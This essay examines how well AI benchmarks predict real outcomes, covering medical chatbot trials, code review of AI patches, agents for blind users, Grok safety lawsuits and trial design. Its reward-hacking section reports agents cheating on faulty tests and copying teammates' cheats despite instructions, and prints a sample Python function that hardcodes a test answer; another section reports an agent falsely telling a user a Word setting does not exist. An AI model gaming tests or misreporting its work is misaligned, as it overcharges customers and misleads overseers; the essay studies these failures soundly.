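The UK trial is the clearest test of how far benchmarks predict results with people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave participants descriptions of ten medical situations, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

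The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
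| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action, so the chatbots had no detectable benefit or harm there. The second result probably matters more to a patient, who can leave the diagnosis to a doctor after deciding to see one.

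The first three rows of the table show that information was lost both on its way to the model and on its way back. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 participants had begun with only part of the necessary information, though seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also often left a correct suggestion out of their answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

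The chatbots also made mistakes that a single exam question would not reveal. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a popular benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a medical situation, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that situation.

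Simulated patients did little better as predictors. The researchers had a language model play the participant and consult each chatbot about each case ten times. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and case, either all ten chose the right course or all ten chose a wrong one.

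The simulations did not even reliably predict which cases people would find hard. When the task was to choose a course of action, if simulated users of GPT-4o did 30 percentage points better on one case than another, real users did only about 10 points better on average. When the task was to name conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated.

The participants received £2.25 each to imagine they were ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models are now far better than all three chatbots. Better models may well ask for missing symptoms and give clearer advice. But the tested models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case, so better medical knowledge alone would not have helped these participants much.

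### Newer trials, including some where assistants helped

A larger trial tested whether a chatbot does better when it interviews the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a Google assistant. One version left users to decide what to mention, while the other four drew out more information, for example by asking when the symptoms began and how severe they were. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, with a response counted as accurate if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one a health professional had given the user.

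The assistant also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56), but the comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they could not ask questions. Only 1,228 users, or 9%, reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers could not verify these reports.

The trial suggests a remedy for the first loss of information that Bean and colleagues found, since an assistant that asks questions depends less on what the user thinks to mention. It did not test the second loss, because the researchers scored the assistant's list of diagnoses and not what users understood or did. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether users were better off than they would have been with a search engine.

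Similar limits apply to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which invited 5,960 US adults to prepare for a medical appointment with one of three assistants. Two followed a structured plan, and the third was a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and people who used the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before they could find out whether the preparation helped at the appointment.

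Tests without users remain common because they are quick and can cover dangerous situations. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes one such test of OpenAI's health assistant, which launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to 60 written cases, the assistant treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. For instance, for a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised getting an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It did recognise strokes and severe allergic reactions.

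That is a serious warning, but it doesn't show how many users come to harm. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way a test presents its cases affects how often a model appears to fail. A real patient might also add a symptom that changes the advice, or ignore the advice and call an ambulance. Fixed tests can be too harsh as well as too generous, but a health service should still investigate a failure like this before patients encounter it.

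### Code that passes its tests

The same gap exists in programming, where automated tests are the usual way to judge an AI model's work. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares those tests with human review. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed all the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and found that none was ready to use without further work.

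Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, and just one of the four had a fault in its main function. The others mostly lacked tests or documentation, or did not follow the project's style. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the code that passed. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so the model may still have saved time.

METR (2026) later asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 code changes written by five AI models. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and 265 of them had passed its automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which changes came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary.

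METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the software or did not solve the problem.

The tests rarely rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 of the problems and found a valid change for only one problem. Other benchmarks may be less fair. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution.

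The AI models had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer as human programmers normally would. METR therefore does not interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now well over a year old. Review by maintainers is closer to an outcome test than the automated tests are, but maintainers are not the people most software serves. They might reject code over its style when customers would have been happy with it, or approve a date picker that a blind customer can't operate.

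### Agents that operate a computer for blind people

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, studied people whom an assistant was directly meant to serve. For three weeks, eight blind people used an AI agent to carry out tasks in programs such as Word and Excel on their own computers. The agent ran on GPT-5 and worked through an interface designed for screen readers. Participants gave it 1,258 commands:

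| Outcome | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task | 661 | 52.5% |
| It completed some of the steps | 431 | 34.3% |
| It failed | 166 | 13.2% |

In the partly completed tasks, the agent finished an average of 68% of the necessary steps. With credit for those steps and none for the failed tasks, its overall score would be about 76%. But partial progress is often useless. In one case, the agent opened Word's export menu and selected PDF but never pressed Save, so it produced no file. In another, it told the user that Word had no setting for custom margins, although it does. A false report like this is particularly unhelpful to someone who can't glance at the screen to check.

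The 52.5% also covers only the commands that people chose to give. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Others stopped asking for certain kinds of task after repeated failures, which would tend to raise the success rate by removing the hardest tasks from the data. A company that measured only completed sessions could see its assistant's score improve as dissatisfied users gave up.

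The researchers repeated the commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5% of them. Newer models would probably do better than all five. Eight people are too few to represent blind computer users, and the study didn't test how participants would have managed alone.

*From Struggle to Success* does make that comparison for AskEase, the assistant that explains each step instead of carrying it out. Twelve screen reader users attempted unfamiliar tasks, sometimes with AskEase and sometimes with their usual tools, including search engines and other AI assistants. They completed significantly more tasks with AskEase and reported less effort and frustration. The researchers were testing their own system with a small group, but their results are much better evidence of benefit than a high benchmark score.

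Participants in the diary study wanted similar help. One told Kodandaram and colleagues, "Sometimes I just need it to tell me where I am." Others wanted the agent to ask before doing anything important. Asking would count as a failure in an evaluation that credited only tasks completed without human involvement.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An AI agent may also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which is a form of reward hacking. Suppose the furniture shop asks an agent to write the code that adds a delivery charge to an order, but someone has made a mistake in the test. The test expects a £40 lamp with £5 delivery to cost £46. An agent could get past it like this:

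```python
def total(price, delivery):
    if price == 40 and delivery == 5:
        return 46
    return price + delivery
```

The code passes, and every customer who buys that lamp pays a pound too much. An honest agent would report the faulty test.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on faulty tests of this kind, with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The instructions forbade cheating. Many of the agents worked in teams and could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. The results below come from several experiments, mostly with one OpenAI model:

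| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But a third of the agents that read the record cheated anyway, perhaps because the rejected code showed them how.

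One sentence in the instructions also had a large effect on cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence and with an empty record. An automated repair loop applies the same rule when it keeps any change that lowers the number of problems a checker reports.

Cheating could carry over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2% of the others did. But on the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

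Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is encouraging, but another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. A buyer would be wise to test the agents in its own system before relying on a model's reputation.

In these experiments, honest code could never pass, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Nobody yet knows how often this happens in ordinary work. But real checkers also make mistakes. A card-security scanner, for example, reported a flaw in BuggyCart that did not exist. A company whose agents share a record could reduce the risk by correcting the faulty test and deleting accepted cheats from the record, because agents still copied cheats labelled "rejected". Warnings helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled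 cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

### Safety claims about Grok

Developers also publish descriptions of their assistants' safeguards, and a customer may rely on these as a shopper relies on a security seal. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, the social media company X and the two former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok over such claims. The states allege that the companies told the public their products were safe while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented.

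*Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the Oregon complaint quotes X's promise of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and a model card for Grok 4. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its safeguards, and this one described safeguards meant to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged deception, while Oregon also objects to the product's design, including a failure to build necessary safeguards. In *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026), Oregon's attorney general said the companies had promoted the lack of safeguards as "spicy mode".

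No court has ruled on these allegations. A spokesperson said the company acts against accounts and notifies the police when users try to defeat its safeguards. Some of the evidence should also be read with caution. A nonprofit estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, but did not assess whether the people in them had consented. Oregon alleges that xAI had only two or three people in its whole safety organisation before it launched an image product in August 2025, but the newspaper report Oregon cites described a narrower team.

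One allegation closely resembles the problem with clean accessibility reports. Oregon says xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in 2025. More than 90% of them initially could not lead to action because they lacked details of the user and location. Robinson notes that both figures match the clearing house's data. Counting the reports would make xAI look diligent, even though most of them initially could not help protect a child.

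Like the FTC's order against accessiBe, the suits are largely about what companies said. But the people harmed are different, because someone who appears in one of these images may never have used Grok. A trial that measured only whether users got what they asked for would count such an image as a success, so evaluators also need to ask who besides the user an assistant could hurt.

### Testing an assistant that repairs a checkout

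Suppose the furniture shop is considering an AI assistant that edits the code of its checkout to make it work for blind customers. The vendor reports 90% fewer alerts. The shop could test whether customers benefit as follows:

| Step | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|
| Define the person's task | Buy a particular desk, choose a delivery date and pay the right amount within 20 minutes, without sighted help |
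| Hide some checks from the developer | Add a discount code, an expired card and a change of address that the vendor has not seen |
| Recruit affected users | Screen reader users with different levels of experience and different screen readers |
| Compare with no assistant | Randomly give half of them the original checkout |
| Record harm and abandonment | Note wrong orders, double payments, requests for help and people who give up |
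| Retest after updates | Repeat part of the test when the checkout, the assistant or its model changes |

The participants would use a copy of the website and a test card, so nobody would lose money. The shop should write down the task and the measure of success before it sees any results. Otherwise it might be tempted to count a customer who reached the payment page as a success.

Hidden checks work only if the system being tested cannot find the answers either. In its 2025 study, METR did not show the agent the tests, but in several attempts the agent found the human programmer's solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. At the shop, the vendor should not be able to practise on the test copy of the website before the trial.

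The number of participants depends on how large an improvement the shop wants to detect. Suppose that 60% of screen reader users can complete an order now, and the shop hopes for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, each group needs

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 82 people

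The 0.7 is the average of the two completion rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller improvements require far more people:

| Improvement in completed orders | People in each group |
|---|---|
| From 60% to 90% | 32 |
| From 60% to 80% | 82 |
| From 60% to 70% | 356 |

The shop could use fewer people if each one tried both versions. Suppose 25% would succeed only with the repaired checkout and 5% only with the original, so completion again rises from 60% to 80%. About 57 people would then be enough, compared with 164 split into two groups. But people learn from their first attempt, so the shop would have to vary the order of the two versions and use a different piece of furniture each time.

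The results must include people who give up. If 58 of the 82 people with the repaired checkout place an order, 14 make a mistake and 10 leave in frustration, the completion rate is 71% (58 of 82). If the shop dropped those who left, the rate would be 81% (58 of 72), and the assistant would appear to have met the target. Bean and colleagues lost 101 participants during their trial, but they checked that people had not dropped out more often from one group than another.

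A trial of this size can miss rare harms. If none of the 82 people pays twice, the true risk could be as high as about 3.6%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. At a shop with 1,000 orders a month from screen reader users, that would mean about 36 double payments a month. The shop should therefore have a separate safeguard against double payments and keep monitoring for them after launch.

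The shop might also add a third group who use a checkout repaired by a human developer. If the assistant raises completion to 80% and the developer raises it to 95%, the assistant has helped but may still be a poor purchase.

### What a test costs

If each participant costs $100 ($60 in payment and $40 of a researcher's time), the trial with 164 people would cost $16,400. A small shop will not pay that, and might struggle to find so many screen reader users. The vendor or a website builder could more easily pay for the trial and find participants. If 2,000 shops use the same checkout template, the trial costs about $8 per shop, though each shop would still have to check any changes it had made to the template.

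A shop can learn a lot by testing with five screen reader users, which costs about $500. If a barrier stops 40% of such customers, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that it will stop at least one of the five. The chance falls to 41% if the barrier stops only 10%.

AI can also make testing cheaper. An agent restricted to the keyboard and a screen reader's output could attempt the checkout every night. If it repeatedly gets stuck at the delivery date, someone should look at the date picker. If it succeeds, the shop has learned much less, because the agent may do better than real customers, just as simulated patients did better than real ones. AI graders are more useful when somebody has compared their marks with human judgement. Breda and colleagues checked their grader against clinicians' assessments before using it to judge more than a thousand diagnoses.

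After each update, the shop could rerun the nightly test and its hidden checks, then invite a few users back if the checkout or the assistant's model has changed substantially. It could also put a phone number near the top of the checkout, where a screen reader user will hear it early. A customer who gets stuck could then order the desk by phone, and the shop would find out which step had failed.
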